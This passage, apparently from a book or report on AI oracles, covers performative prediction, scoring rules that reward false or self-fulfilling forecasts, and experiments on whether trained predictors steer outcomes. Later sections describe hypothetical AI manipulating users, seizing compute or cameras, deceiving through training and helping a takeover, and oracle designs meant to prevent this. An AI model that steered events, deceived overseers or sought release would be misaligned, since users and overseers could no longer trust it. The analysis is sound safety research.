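
Newer studies compare the people a forecast would select with those who would benefit from help. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) used two randomised experiments with more than 53,000 college students in New York. Some students received extra texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37 to 43 per cent.

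Athey and colleagues used the randomised data to estimate how many students would have applied under different rules for choosing whom to remind. Choosing those least likely to apply on their own did very poorly, though a college that could remind only half its students might naturally do this. The best approach was to start with students who had a middling chance of applying and leave those with the lowest chance until last. Reminding half the students in this order would have achieved about 75 per cent of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50 per cent for a random half. The researchers suggest that reminders work best on students who need only a small push.

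The opposite happened in Johnson County, Kansas, where mental health outreach meant to keep people from returning to jail helped those at highest risk most. Staff could contact about 100 people a month. Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, first tested their model for predicting who would return on past data, where 82 of the 100 people it ranked highest went back to jail within a year. They then ran a field trial to check the forecasts and measure the effect of the outreach at different levels of risk. In the trial, more than half of the highest-risk group returned to jail in the following year.

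Ranking people by risk was therefore a good way to choose whom to help in Kansas and a bad one in New York. Researchers could not have learned this from the predictions' accuracy, so they had to measure the effect of the help itself. The developers of a homelessness model in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) planned to do this in two stages. First, they listed 100 people at risk while officials went on allocating rental assistance as before. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, about as many as the developers had expected. For the second stage, they planned a randomised trial to test whether the assistance prevents homelessness.

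### What a more capable oracle would change

Making the model more capable would not, by itself, have fixed the asthma forecast. Under existing care, pneumonia patients with asthma do die less often than others with pneumonia, so even a perfect predictor of deaths under that care would forecast a lower death rate for them.

A more capable oracle, however, could also answer the causal question. Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models gives some reason to expect this. If asked what would happen to a patient with asthma sent home by the hospital, such an oracle could warn that she might die. It might draw on physiology and drug trials as well as hospital records. Medical researchers already build models for such questions. According to Balcarcel and colleagues, these models ideally use data from randomised trials, and otherwise rely on strong assumptions about unrecorded factors that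 affect both treatment and outcome.

Developers would find it harder to check the causal answers, because each patient either goes home or stays in hospital, and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. A randomised trial can test an oracle's answers about groups of patients, but most decisions have not been tested in a trial. The effect of an action is then a latent fact, and training could produce an evaluation simulator that reports whatever effect its evaluators expect.

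Users also have to know to ask the causal question. Someone deciding which pneumonia patients to admit might naturally ask, "How dangerous is pneumonia for someone with asthma?", and acting on a truthful answer could kill patients. The researchers in the 1990s were suspicious of the answer because it contradicted what doctors already knew. People who consult an oracle about something they don't understand often won't know enough to notice such a contradiction. The oracle could point out the problem itself, but only by working out what the user is trying to decide, as an advisor would.

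Even a causal question has to specify the action. Sending a patient home with daily visits from a nurse is different from sending her home alone, and a high-risk label in Wisconsin could lead to tutoring in one school and nothing in another. The question also has to name the right outcome, such as flooding in the streets instead of the reading at the bridge. And if the flood officer publishes the oracle's forecast, publishing it is another action with its own effects, so several different forecasts may each come true if published.

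## Forecasts that change the outcome they describe

An oracle's forecast that a bank will fail may start the run that ruins the bank. This is a performative prediction, meaning that announcing it changes the probability of the event. The forecast of a safe night that kept the flood volunteers at home was another. The oracle can't simply work out the probability of such an event and report it, because the probability depends on the report, and the report with the best score may even be false.

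### The reaction function

Let p be the probability an oracle announces for some event, and let f(p) be the event's actual probability once people have heard the forecast and responded. This f is the reaction function. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if

f(p) = p,

so that it is still correct after people have acted on it. On a graph of f, the self-consistent forecasts lie where the curve meets the diagonal.

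For tomorrow's rain, f is a flat line because forecasts do not affect the weather, and only one answer is correct. The curve slopes downwards when a forecast makes itself less likely to come true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which then fills up as drivers switch to it. The curve slopes upwards when a forecast helps to bring the event about. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The estimate has this effect once the bank acts on it, even if the bank never publishes it.

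The slope also affects how many forecasts are self-consistent. A falling curve can meet the diagonal only once. To meet it at both 0.50 and 0.98, a smooth curve has to rise by 0.48 between them, so somewhere in that range an extra percentage point in the forecast must add at least a point to the true probability. An effect that strong is most plausible where people copy one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers.

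### From Morgenstern to machine learning

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. The sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), where a sound bank fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. By contrast, he noted, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts in the same year, answered Morgenstern by proving that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever f, the function from the announced forecast to the resulting outcome, is continuous. For a single probability p, the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal at p =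 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1, so if f is continuous, the graph must meet the diagonal at some point, where the announced probability equals the resulting one.

The proof does not establish where the curve meets the diagonal. Palacio-Vera objects that finding this point requires knowing f, including how far people will believe the forecast. Perdomo (2025) partly answers this objection in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. A forecaster who makes many similar predictions and observes the results can learn to make accurate ones without knowing f in advance, and the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. The method works even where f jumps, as when a school gives extra help to every student below a cutoff, although the forecaster may then have to choose at random between two nearby numbers. Because the method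 needs many similar cases, it would help with predictions about thousands of students but not with predicting whether one particular bank will fail.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning and separated two goals that coincide when predictions have no effect. A performatively stable model scores at least as well as any other model on the outcomes that its own predictions lead to. A performatively optimal model scores at least as well as any other when each model is scored on the outcomes that its own predictions lead to. With a strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the true probability is optimal when forecasts have no effect), a probability forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent, but an optimal forecast may not be self-consistent.

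### Why near-certainty scores well

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures the forecaster's error and is zero when p = q. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is and is largest when q is one half. Normally the forecaster has no control over q and can only reduce the error. But if the forecast influences the event, so that q = f(p), changing the forecast changes both terms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that a forecaster can therefore predict well either by learning how the world is or by steering it towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

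Consider a bank for which forecasts of 0.50 and 0.98 are both self-consistent. If depositors hear that the chance of failure is 50 per cent, some withdraw their money and others wait, and the bank fails half the time. If they hear 98 per cent, nearly everyone withdraws and the bank almost always fails. Neither forecast contains any error, so each has an expected loss of p(1 − p):

- 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25
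- 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, or about 0.02.

Developers who select oracles for low loss will therefore favour the one that announces the near-certain failure. They would find its record accurate, because banks to which it gives a 98 per cent chance of failure do fail 98 per cent of the time. The oracle is also honest, since it reports the probability it assigns to failure given its own announcement.

The Brier score rewards certainty, regardless of which outcome is certain. A forecast of 0.02, if it were self-consistent, would have the same expected loss as 0.98 and would leave the bank almost safe. Rubi and Johannes argue in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that, because human life is chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everybody is dead. However, scoring can only reward outcomes that some available forecast would bring about, and announcing a probability about one bank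 cannot kill everybody.

Other scoring rules have the same bias. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a self-consistent forecast that lies between two others never has the best score of the three. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and

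f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier score, 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24, while 0.1 and 0.9 tie at 0.09.

Researchers disagree about whether to welcome steering. Perdomo describes a case in which the true probability is always one percentage point closer to one half than the forecast. A forecaster who alternates between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average and passes essentially every calibration test, but has an expected loss of about 0.25, the worst possible. Announcing 0 or 1 would reduce the loss to 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should use its influence, since people make social predictions to change things, such as predicting disease to cure it. But a lower Brier loss only means that the outcome is easier to predict, and a forecast that made a bank certain to fail would also lower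 the loss. Developers who want steering to do good would have to grade how good the outcomes are, and a system trained on those grades would no longer be a pure forecaster.

### When a false forecast scores best

In the example with 0.50 and 0.98, scoring at least rewards a true forecast. In other cases, it can reward a false one, even when only one forecast is self-consistent.

Take a second bank, with some bad loans and calmer depositors. It has a 20 per cent chance of failing if the oracle announces no risk at all, and every ten points in the forecast add five points to the true probability:

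f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

The only self-consistent forecast is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

| Forecast | True probability | Squared error | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The expected loss is 0.2 + 0.1p, so a forecast of 0 scores best. That forecast is false, because the true probability is then 0.2, and it is dishonest if the oracle knows this. The error adds 0.04 to the oracle's expected loss, but the outcome has become more predictable, which reduces the loss by 0.08.

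This false forecast makes the bank safer because fewer depositors withdraw, but it puts the risk of failure at zero when the true risk is 0.2. A small change would reverse the effect. If the risk under a forecast of zero were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the self-consistent forecast would be 0.6, but the best-scoring forecast would be 1, and announcing certain failure would raise the true probability from 0.6 to 0.8.

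The same thing happens in the newspaper example. The best self-consistent forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9, each have an expected loss of 0.09. A forecast of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.054, because it makes the probability of a run 0.946.

Developers can reach the honest forecast by retraining the oracle repeatedly. If it first forecasts 0 for many banks like the second one, 20 per cent of them fail, so the developers retrain it to forecast 0.2. Then 30 per cent fail, and after the next retraining 35 per cent, and the forecasts approach 0.4. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is suitably well behaved and predictions do not affect outcomes too strongly. But as the forecasts for these banks get closer to the actual failure rate, the expected loss rises from 0.20 to 0.24. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which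 methods for finding stable models lead to the model with the highest loss of all.

### Why proper scoring rules fail

Oesterheld and colleagues examined whether a better scoring rule could fix this. The two-outcome case depends on one equation. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p, with higher scores better. (For the Brier score, G(p) is minus the loss, or −p(1 − p).) If f and the scoring rule are smooth, the best-scoring forecast, unless it is exactly 0 or 1, satisfies

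p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p) / G″(p).

The left side is the error in the forecast. The slope of the reaction function, f′(p), measures how strongly a small change in the forecast affects the event. G′ is the slope of G, and G″ is the rate at which that slope changes. The error is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event (f′(p) = 0) or G is at its lowest point (G′(p) = 0). Strict propriety requires G to curve upwards, so it has at most one lowest point, which is at one half under the Brier score.

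An honest forecast therefore scores best only by coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the reaction function f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of also being optimal. They also show that weak influence does not guarantee honesty. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function with a slope below one for which p is the only self-consistent forecast, yet another forecast scores better.

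For the Brier score, the equation becomes

p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − ½).

When forecasts are self-fulfilling, the slope is positive and the best-scoring forecast is exaggerated, meaning it is further from one half than the true probability. When forecasts are self-defeating, the best-scoring forecast is closer to one half than the true probability. Suppose flood warnings bring out volunteers who make a flood less likely, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. The self-consistent forecast is 0.6, but 0.575 scores slightly better. The weaker warning brings out fewer volunteers, which raises the true probability to about 0.61 and makes the flood a little easier to predict.

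### What a better rule can repair

With two outcomes, developers can make the error as small as they like by choosing a rule for which G′/G″ is small enough everywhere. For example, an exponential rule with G′(p) = e^(Kp) makes G′/G″ equal to 1/K. If the slope of f never exceeds 0.5, setting K to 50 keeps the error within one percentage point.

However, this scoring rule penalizes some errors far more than others. The penalty for a small misreport grows in proportion to e^(Kp), so with K = 50 it is about 4,000 times as large near a probability of two thirds as near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. An AI trained with such a rule might forecast badly wherever the penalties are small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with this kind of guarantee has the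 same defect, and that for a given strength of influence, the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Developers also need to know in advance how steep f can be.

The repaired rule still does not reward all self-consistent forecasts equally. The exponential G always rises, so the highest self-consistent forecast gets the best score. For the bank, whose self-consistent forecasts are 0.50 and 0.98, that is 0.98. Developers could make 0.50 score best by applying the rule to the bank's survival instead, but they would first have to decide which outcome is better.

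With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. If a bank might survive, fail or merge with a rival, a forecast is a point in a triangle instead of a point on a line. The triangle contains curves of forecasts that would all earn the same score if they were honest. An oracle can move its forecast along such a curve and lose little score, and for some reaction functions the move changes the true probabilities in a way that raises the score. The proof constructs such a reaction function for every proper scoring rule.

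This impossibility result is weaker in practice than it sounds. When the forecast has little influence, the proven lower bound on the error is only about 0.013 times the strength of that influence. The true minimum may be larger, but the theorem does not rule out a well-chosen rule that keeps errors too small to matter. The theorem also concerns the worst reaction function for each rule, which may not resemble any real one.

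### How large the errors are in simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated the errors that the Brier score rewards. For two outcomes, they used linear reaction functions with slopes between 0 and 1. The best-scoring forecast can miss the true probability by up to half the slope, and for slopes up to 0.5 the largest errors in the simulations reached this limit. If raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the true probability by one point, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by as much as five points.

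For forecasts over five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and obtained results for 948, because the rest took too long to compute. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the list of reported probabilities and the list of true ones. The average error was 0.100, about the same as the error from wrongly moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The error was above 0.138 in a quarter of cases. The optimal forecasts were even further from the self-consistent ones, at an average distance of 0.152.

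The size of the error depended more on where the self-consistent forecast lay than on how strongly forecasts affected outcomes. Errors tended to be larger when the self-consistent forecast was far from giving all five outcomes equal probability. Similarly, the error in the two-outcome equation grows with the distance from one half.

These figures describe what the score rewards in a simulated world where forecasts strongly affect outcomes. Each outcome distribution is a mixture of five random ones, and the forecast sets the proportions. The researchers did not measure how people react to real forecasts, so a bank regulator cannot tell from the simulations whether the error would be seven points or a tiny fraction of one. The simulations also do not show whether a trained oracle would exploit the incentive.

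### Influence and the choice between answers

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) worries that several answers to a question may be self-consistent, and that whatever picks one of them has a power that the questioner never granted. He argues that influence itself is not the problem to solve, since people consult an oracle to inform what they do, and only an oracle that everyone ignored would have no influence.

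In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how hard people work and how much funding the startup gets. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. The 0.8 forecast is unstable, because announcing a slightly higher number would raise the chance of success above that number, and repeated revisions would bring the forecast to 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the startup's success to its failure. A perfectly honest oracle with the best possible score among the self-consistent forecasts could announce either one.

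With the second bank, the oracle has influence but not this further power. Its forecast affects the depositors and may make the bank more or less likely to fail than if the oracle had kept silent, but 0.4 is the only self-consistent forecast, so it is the only honest answer. Requiring honesty therefore determines what the oracle will say about the second bank, but not about the startup.

The forecast that retraining settles on depends on where the developers happen to start. In the newspaper example, repeated retraining moves a starting forecast of 0.55 down to 0.1, and one of 0.65 up to 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than choosing the forecast with the best score, because the starting point is not optimised for any goal. An unlucky starting point could still lead to a bad outcome for the bank's customers.

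Rubi and Johannes consider a stock market in which investors trust an oracle so much that prices rise if it predicts a rise and fall if it predicts a fall. Both forecasts are self-consistent, and to choose the one that is better for people, the oracle would need to know which outcome people ought to want. Its developers would then have to give it the right values, a problem they had hoped to avoid by building an oracle instead of an agent.

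## Whether an oracle would manipulate its users

A scoring rule can reward steering without producing an oracle that steers. For the second bank, the best-scoring forecast was false, but an oracle would announce it only if training had led it to choose answers by their effects. The argument that training would do this has three steps:

1. An oracle's answers affect the world, because people act on them.
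2. Some of these effects make the oracle's task easier.
3. Training favours systems that exploit such effects.

People disagree about whether training favours manipulating users, which depends on how developers train the oracle. Few dispute that forecasts can change events, or that some events are easier to predict than others.

### What a predictor could gain by steering

An oracle's answer could improve its accuracy on the current question, as when it announces the bank's near-certain failure, or on later ones. Rubi and Johannes describe oracles that take later questions into account. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises its total error benefits if people stop asking. Either might give a poor answer now to get the future it benefits from. Researchers call a predictor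 myopic if it makes each answer as accurate as possible and ignores the effect on other answers. A myopic oracle gains nothing from easier questions later, but it could still announce the bank's failure to make its current answer more accurate.

People can refuse to go along with a forecast they dislike. Hubinger and colleagues point out that self-fulfilling forecasts will therefore tend to look good to their readers, and that this could lead a steering oracle to search for predictable futures that look good but aren't. Rubi and Johannes think this pressure may be limited, because a forecast only has to look good enough for people to act on it. Refusal fails when people cannot coordinate. If investors hear that share prices will fall, each does better by selling, even though all would prefer prices to rise.

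### Feedback from outcomes the answers influenced

Training can directly reward an oracle for steering if developers grade it on outcomes that its own answers have influenced. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests when learning methods respond to such a reward. It calls an incentive "hidden" if the incentive exists but the learning method does not lead the system to pursue it.

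In their simplest test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each of which averages zero. The score is the squared error, so the best guess for both is zero. But whenever the system predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round and therefore perfectly predictable. Let σ² be the variance of that other number when the system does not steer. The variance of the first is 1. The expected losses per round are then

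- honest predictions: 1 + σ²
- steering, with a prediction just above 0.5: 1 + 0.5² = 1.25.

Steering pays whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

Ordinary gradient descent almost never found this strategy. It adjusts each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the latest error, which pulls a prediction of 0.5 back towards zero. Steering reduces the error on a different number one round later, so the adjustment does not reinforce the steering prediction.

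The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the systems often learned to steer. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to predict above 0.5, and the method copies that learner because it scores well.

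The second bank shows the same difference. Repeated retraining moved its forecast towards the honest 0.4, while choosing the forecast with the best score led to 0. A weather service could make the mistake of choosing by score even if its oracles learned only from old records. If it published a different oracle's forecasts in each of 20 towns and each year copied the oracle with the best results, it would favour any oracle whose forecasts happened to make its town more predictable.

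A system designed to ignore future rewards may still act in ways that increase them. Krueger and colleagues also tested learning algorithms in a game where cooperating lowers the reward in the current round and raises it in the next. One algorithm, set to value only the current reward, still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three out of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to cooperate in rounds where its earlier cooperation had already raised the reward. A predictor that learns from records of its own published forecasts could pick up a similar correlation.

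The researchers then simulated a news site whose system predicts which article a reader will click and puts that article at the top. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Among systems that were more than 60 per cent accurate, those trained this way changed the readers more than equally accurate systems that were not. The simulation assumed that seeing an article makes readers more interested in its topic, so it shows that selection can speed up such changes, but it does not show how real readers respond.

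Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to steer by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit went to whichever learner came next. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

Human ratings can create the same problem, because an answer may affect the person who rates it. Krueger and colleagues note that a system could then improve its score by changing what people want. Sycophancy is a milder case, in which the system adapts to the rater's opinion instead of changing it.

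### What past data leave open

Developers can avoid this feedback by training only on records from before the oracle existed. The oracle's forecasts can't change last year's rainfall, so steering events never improves its training score. This is one form of consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of people using the system's answers.

It is a good reply to the worry about feedback, but it doesn't settle what the oracle will do once people use it. As Hubinger and colleagues observe, past data never reward an oracle for taking its own influence into account, but never penalise it for doing so either. Consider two policies:

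- Report the probability you estimate.
- Give the answer with the best expected score.

A proper scoring rule makes the two policies give identical answers on past data. They can differ only when the answer affects the outcome, which never happens in training. Developers face the same difficulty with the honest reporter and the evaluation simulator.

An oracle could handle its own influence in several ways. It might predict what will happen after people hear its forecast, predict what would happen if it made none, or treat the published forecast as the work of another system. Hubinger and colleagues add that a language model's training text probably includes people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions, so the model could learn to reason this way without being rewarded for influencing outcomes.

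Rubi and Johannes argue that if training favours simpler systems, it should favour the honest policy. Both policies require estimating the probabilities, but choosing the best-scoring answer takes a further calculation that brings no benefit in training. A preference for simplicity is more promising here than it was for the honest reporter, which needs a dictionary that may grow with the predictor. But this preference is only a tendency, and nobody knows how strong it would be in a very capable system.

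### A predictor that learns to plan

A more ambitious argument is that a powerful predictor could become goal-directed even if every training example comes from the past. Difficult predictions require many internal decisions, such as which evidence to examine, which line of reasoning to continue and when to stop. Training rewards the system for making these decisions well, so it might develop a general ability to choose whatever improves its accuracy.

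If an oracle came to understand that it runs on a computer and that people act on its outputs, it could improve its accuracy in new ways. For example, it could gain more computing power, or take over the camera whose images it predicts and make it show a blank screen forever. A system that has used all its earlier abilities to predict better might use these new ones too.

An oracle's general intelligence does not by itself imply that it would manipulate its users. A system can plan its own calculations without having any preference about the world outside them. The argument that an oracle would manipulate people assumes that training would lead a system that plans its calculations to have such preferences too. Whether training would do this is another form of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and the defenders of oracles.

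Because training is gradual, there is some reason to doubt that an oracle would manipulate its users. Before gradient descent produced a planner that could reliably tell training from real use, it would probably produce less reliable ones. These would sometimes try to steer outcomes during training, where steering gains nothing, and their predictions would be less accurate as a result. Training would then weaken the planning.

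A planner might never go through a stage of steering clumsily. It would predict normally while it was too weak to steer, and by the time it could steer, it might be clever enough to wait until training ended. But many other systems would also predict well in training and do something else afterwards, such as crash or output the same picture forever. Fitting the training data is therefore no reason to expect a planner in particular.

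Hubinger and colleagues consider whether a system with some other goal might predict well only because doing so helps it get through training. A common reason to expect such deceptive systems is that their goals may be simpler than the goal developers want. Satisfying human preferences is a complicated goal to specify, even for a system that understands the world well. Outputting the most probable next observation is a much simpler goal, so a deceptive system would have less of a simplicity advantage over a system trained to do that, or none.

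However, a predictor also has to specify which observations it is predicting, such as whatever appeared on certain websites from 2015 to 2022, or any stream of data that resembles its training set. Hubinger and colleagues worry that "do whatever gets you the most power" could be a shorter specification that leads to the same predictions. They still consider a pure predictor the easiest case they know of for getting a powerful system to pursue the intended goal. They warn that further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful actions, could weaken some of the reasons for that view.

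There is almost no experimental evidence on whether an oracle would manipulate its users. The tests by Krueger and colleagues appear to be the only published experiments on whether systems trained to predict will steer what they predict, and their simplest predictors had just two adjustable numbers. Such a system cannot plan, so the fact that it did not steer outcomes under ordinary training is no evidence about a predictor that can plan. Experiments on today's AI assistants don't answer the question either, because after training them to predict, developers usually also train them on human ratings and completed tasks.

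### Predicting a dangerous AI

A predictor with no goals could still output manipulative text if it predicts what a manipulative AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, and the article ended with a statement that "an AI writer" had written it. They took this as a sign that the model assigned a high probability to an AI author, although its further training might also have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

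A request for exceptional work makes an AI author more likely. In 1990, an extraordinarily strong game of chess would almost certainly have come from human players, whereas by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a computer. Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose a predictor believes that AI systems write 1 per cent of reports on flood control, and that one in 1,000 of their reports is brilliant, compared with one in a million of those by people. If a user asks it to continue a brilliant report, the probability that an AI wrote it is

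(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.91.

If one in ten of the AI systems that write brilliant reports is trying to deceive its readers, the user has about a 9 per cent chance of getting a prediction of deceptive text.

A predictor does not have to be superintelligent for its imitation of a malign superintelligence to be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to say exactly what such an AI would say. Taking that person's advice would be unwise, even though the imitation would be imperfect. The training data also don't have to contain any text by a malign superintelligence, as long as the predictor assigns some probability to one existing.

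An honest oracle can produce manipulative text without trying to manipulate anyone. It chooses text because it is probable, and the probable text may be what another AI would have written to influence readers. The danger is greatest when people ask for long documents or plans, because an imagined author's aims can shape these much more than they can shape a single probability.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that asking a predictor for documents from the future is fairly safe if dangerous AI is unlikely to exist by then, but people also have less need of the predictor's help in that case. If dangerous AI is likely, the predictor is more likely to write what such an AI would write. They recommend never asking for work beyond the predictor's abilities, since such a request makes it more likely to imitate an AI author without improving the result.

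More elaborate scenarios are easier to doubt. In one, an oracle concludes that a future AI will take over, study the oracle's internal workings, and fill the solar system with copies of a text that would turn the oracle against people. That text would then be the most common continuation of the user's question, so the oracle outputs it today and brings about the takeover. The future AI would have to take over, find a text with this power, and choose to copy it widely. The oracle would have to foresee all this, work out the text in advance, and consider it more probable than any ordinary answer. If each of these six steps had a 50 per cent chance given the earlier ones, the probability of the whole sequence would be below 2 per cent. That would still be alarmingly high for a catastrophe, but there is no evidence that the steps are anywhere near that likely.

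Hubinger and colleagues' basic worry depends on far fewer assumptions. The user has to ask for something that a person is very unlikely to have written, and the predictor has to rate a deceptive AI as a plausible author.

### Does acting on the answers make an oracle an agent?

Some critics think an oracle becomes an agent as soon as anybody uses its answers. In an online discussion of the Scientist AI paper by Bengio and colleagues, one participant argued that a system is an agent if people carry out the experiments it suggests or act on its advice in any way.

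Another participant replied that one could test for agency by checking whether a system changes its outputs depending on how people will respond. An agent has to do this because it selects its outputs to cause a certain outcome, even if people try to prevent it. An oracle's outputs depend only on what is true, so if people responded differently, it would give the same answer and the outcome would change.

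Suppose a severe storm will flood the town unless the flood officer closes the barrier. The officer asks whether the storm is severe or mild.

| Officer's response | Agent that wants a flood | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the barrier only if the answer is "severe" | "Mild", and the town floods | "Severe", and the town stays dry |
| Distrusts the system and does the opposite | "Severe", and the town floods | "Severe", and the town floods |

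The agent gets the flood it wants in both cases by changing its answer. The oracle's answer also has an effect in both cases, but that effect depends on how the officer responds.

The participant who proposed the test set aside self-fulfilling prophecies, which complicate it. The honest forecast for the second bank was 0.4. If depositors were calmer, so that raising the forecast by ten percentage points raised the true probability by only two, the honest forecast would be 0.25. An honest oracle would therefore change its answer when people's responses change, but the bank's actual risk would also change. An agent that wanted the bank to fail would pick whichever forecast made failure most likely. It would announce certain failure to nervous depositors, and no risk to depositors who always did the opposite of what a forecast suggested. An oracle that chooses forecasts for their score behaves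 like this agent, except that it aims for a predictable outcome rather than a failed bank.

### Running whatever code the oracle supplies

Another participant raised a harder case, in which people ask an oracle what code to put into a robot and then run whatever it supplies. Could an oracle trained only to be truthful still push the world towards a particular outcome?

If someone asks a truthful oracle which program will make a robot clear a blocked drain, the oracle has to supply one that does. The robot then pursues that outcome and may work around people who get in its way. The oracle still passes the test if its answer does not depend on what people will do with the code. But the system as a whole is an agent, and its goal of clearing the drain comes from the question.

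The test assumes that the truth determines the oracle's answer, but this may not hold when the oracle is asked for a program. Thousands of programs might clear the drain, including some that damage the street, and all of them would be correct answers. Something other than truth must determine which one the oracle supplies, and it could favour outcomes nobody asked for. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related risk in their own design. They warn that asking their system for action plans could reintroduce some dangers of agency, because sampling plans that are likely to succeed may resemble maximising a reward.

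The participants also disagreed about how much training can do to prevent agency. The defender of the test described a range of training signals. At one end is a system that takes many actions a second over several years and is trained on a company's share price. If it learns the task well, it will almost certainly become a powerful agent. At the other end is a system graded directly on its outputs, regardless of what they cause. This system is much less likely to be an agent, because its training hasn't selected for the ability to bring about outcomes.

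A critic accepted that moving towards the safer end would help, but thought the paper drew too sharp a line. A program that rates chess moves becomes a player once somebody plays the move it rates highest. The critic also argued that any system that predicts agents over long periods must learn how agents achieve their goals, and might apply this knowledge to itself. Another participant pointed out that a less agentic method might need more computing power to reach the same ability, which could bring back some of the agency it was meant to avoid. Nobody in the discussion had measured the size of this effect.

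### Telling manipulation from bad selection

The test does help separate manipulation from the harm users cause by how they choose plans. In the SmartVault example, the oracle would give the tampering plan the same high probability of good footage even if the owner meant to carry out the plan with the worst predicted footage, or no plan at all. The owner's rule for choosing plans therefore causes the loss of the diamond. A manipulative oracle would adjust its probabilities to the owner's rule so that the owner chose the plan it favoured.

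Developers could test for manipulation by asking about facts that no answer can change, such as whether it rained in the valley last night. They could toss a coin to decide how the flood officer will respond, tell the oracle the result, and compare its answers across tosses. The toss is needed because an officer's own decision to evacuate might be evidence of rain. An honest oracle should give the same answer either way. If the answers differ, the oracle is responding to something other than the evidence about rain, though this could be sycophancy rather than an attempt to steer events. Consistent answers would be weaker evidence, because a capable manipulator might recognise the test.

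Better training could prevent manipulation, but it would not help the vault's owner, whose oracle already tells the truth.

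## Oracle designs meant to remove the incentive to manipulate

Researchers have proposed several designs in which an oracle would gain nothing by manipulating its users, even if training had produced a system that would try. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and cares only about its reward. It also knows at least one answer that would get people to release it, and being released would bring it the highest reward. They reason that a design that is safe under these assumptions should also be safe with weaker systems.

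### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Their main proposal, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that can be measured later, and the oracle writes down an answer.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. This happens rarely.
3. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then do people read what it wrote.
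4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits until F is known, scores the answer and gives the oracle its reward.

The reward is therefore

R′ = I_E · R,

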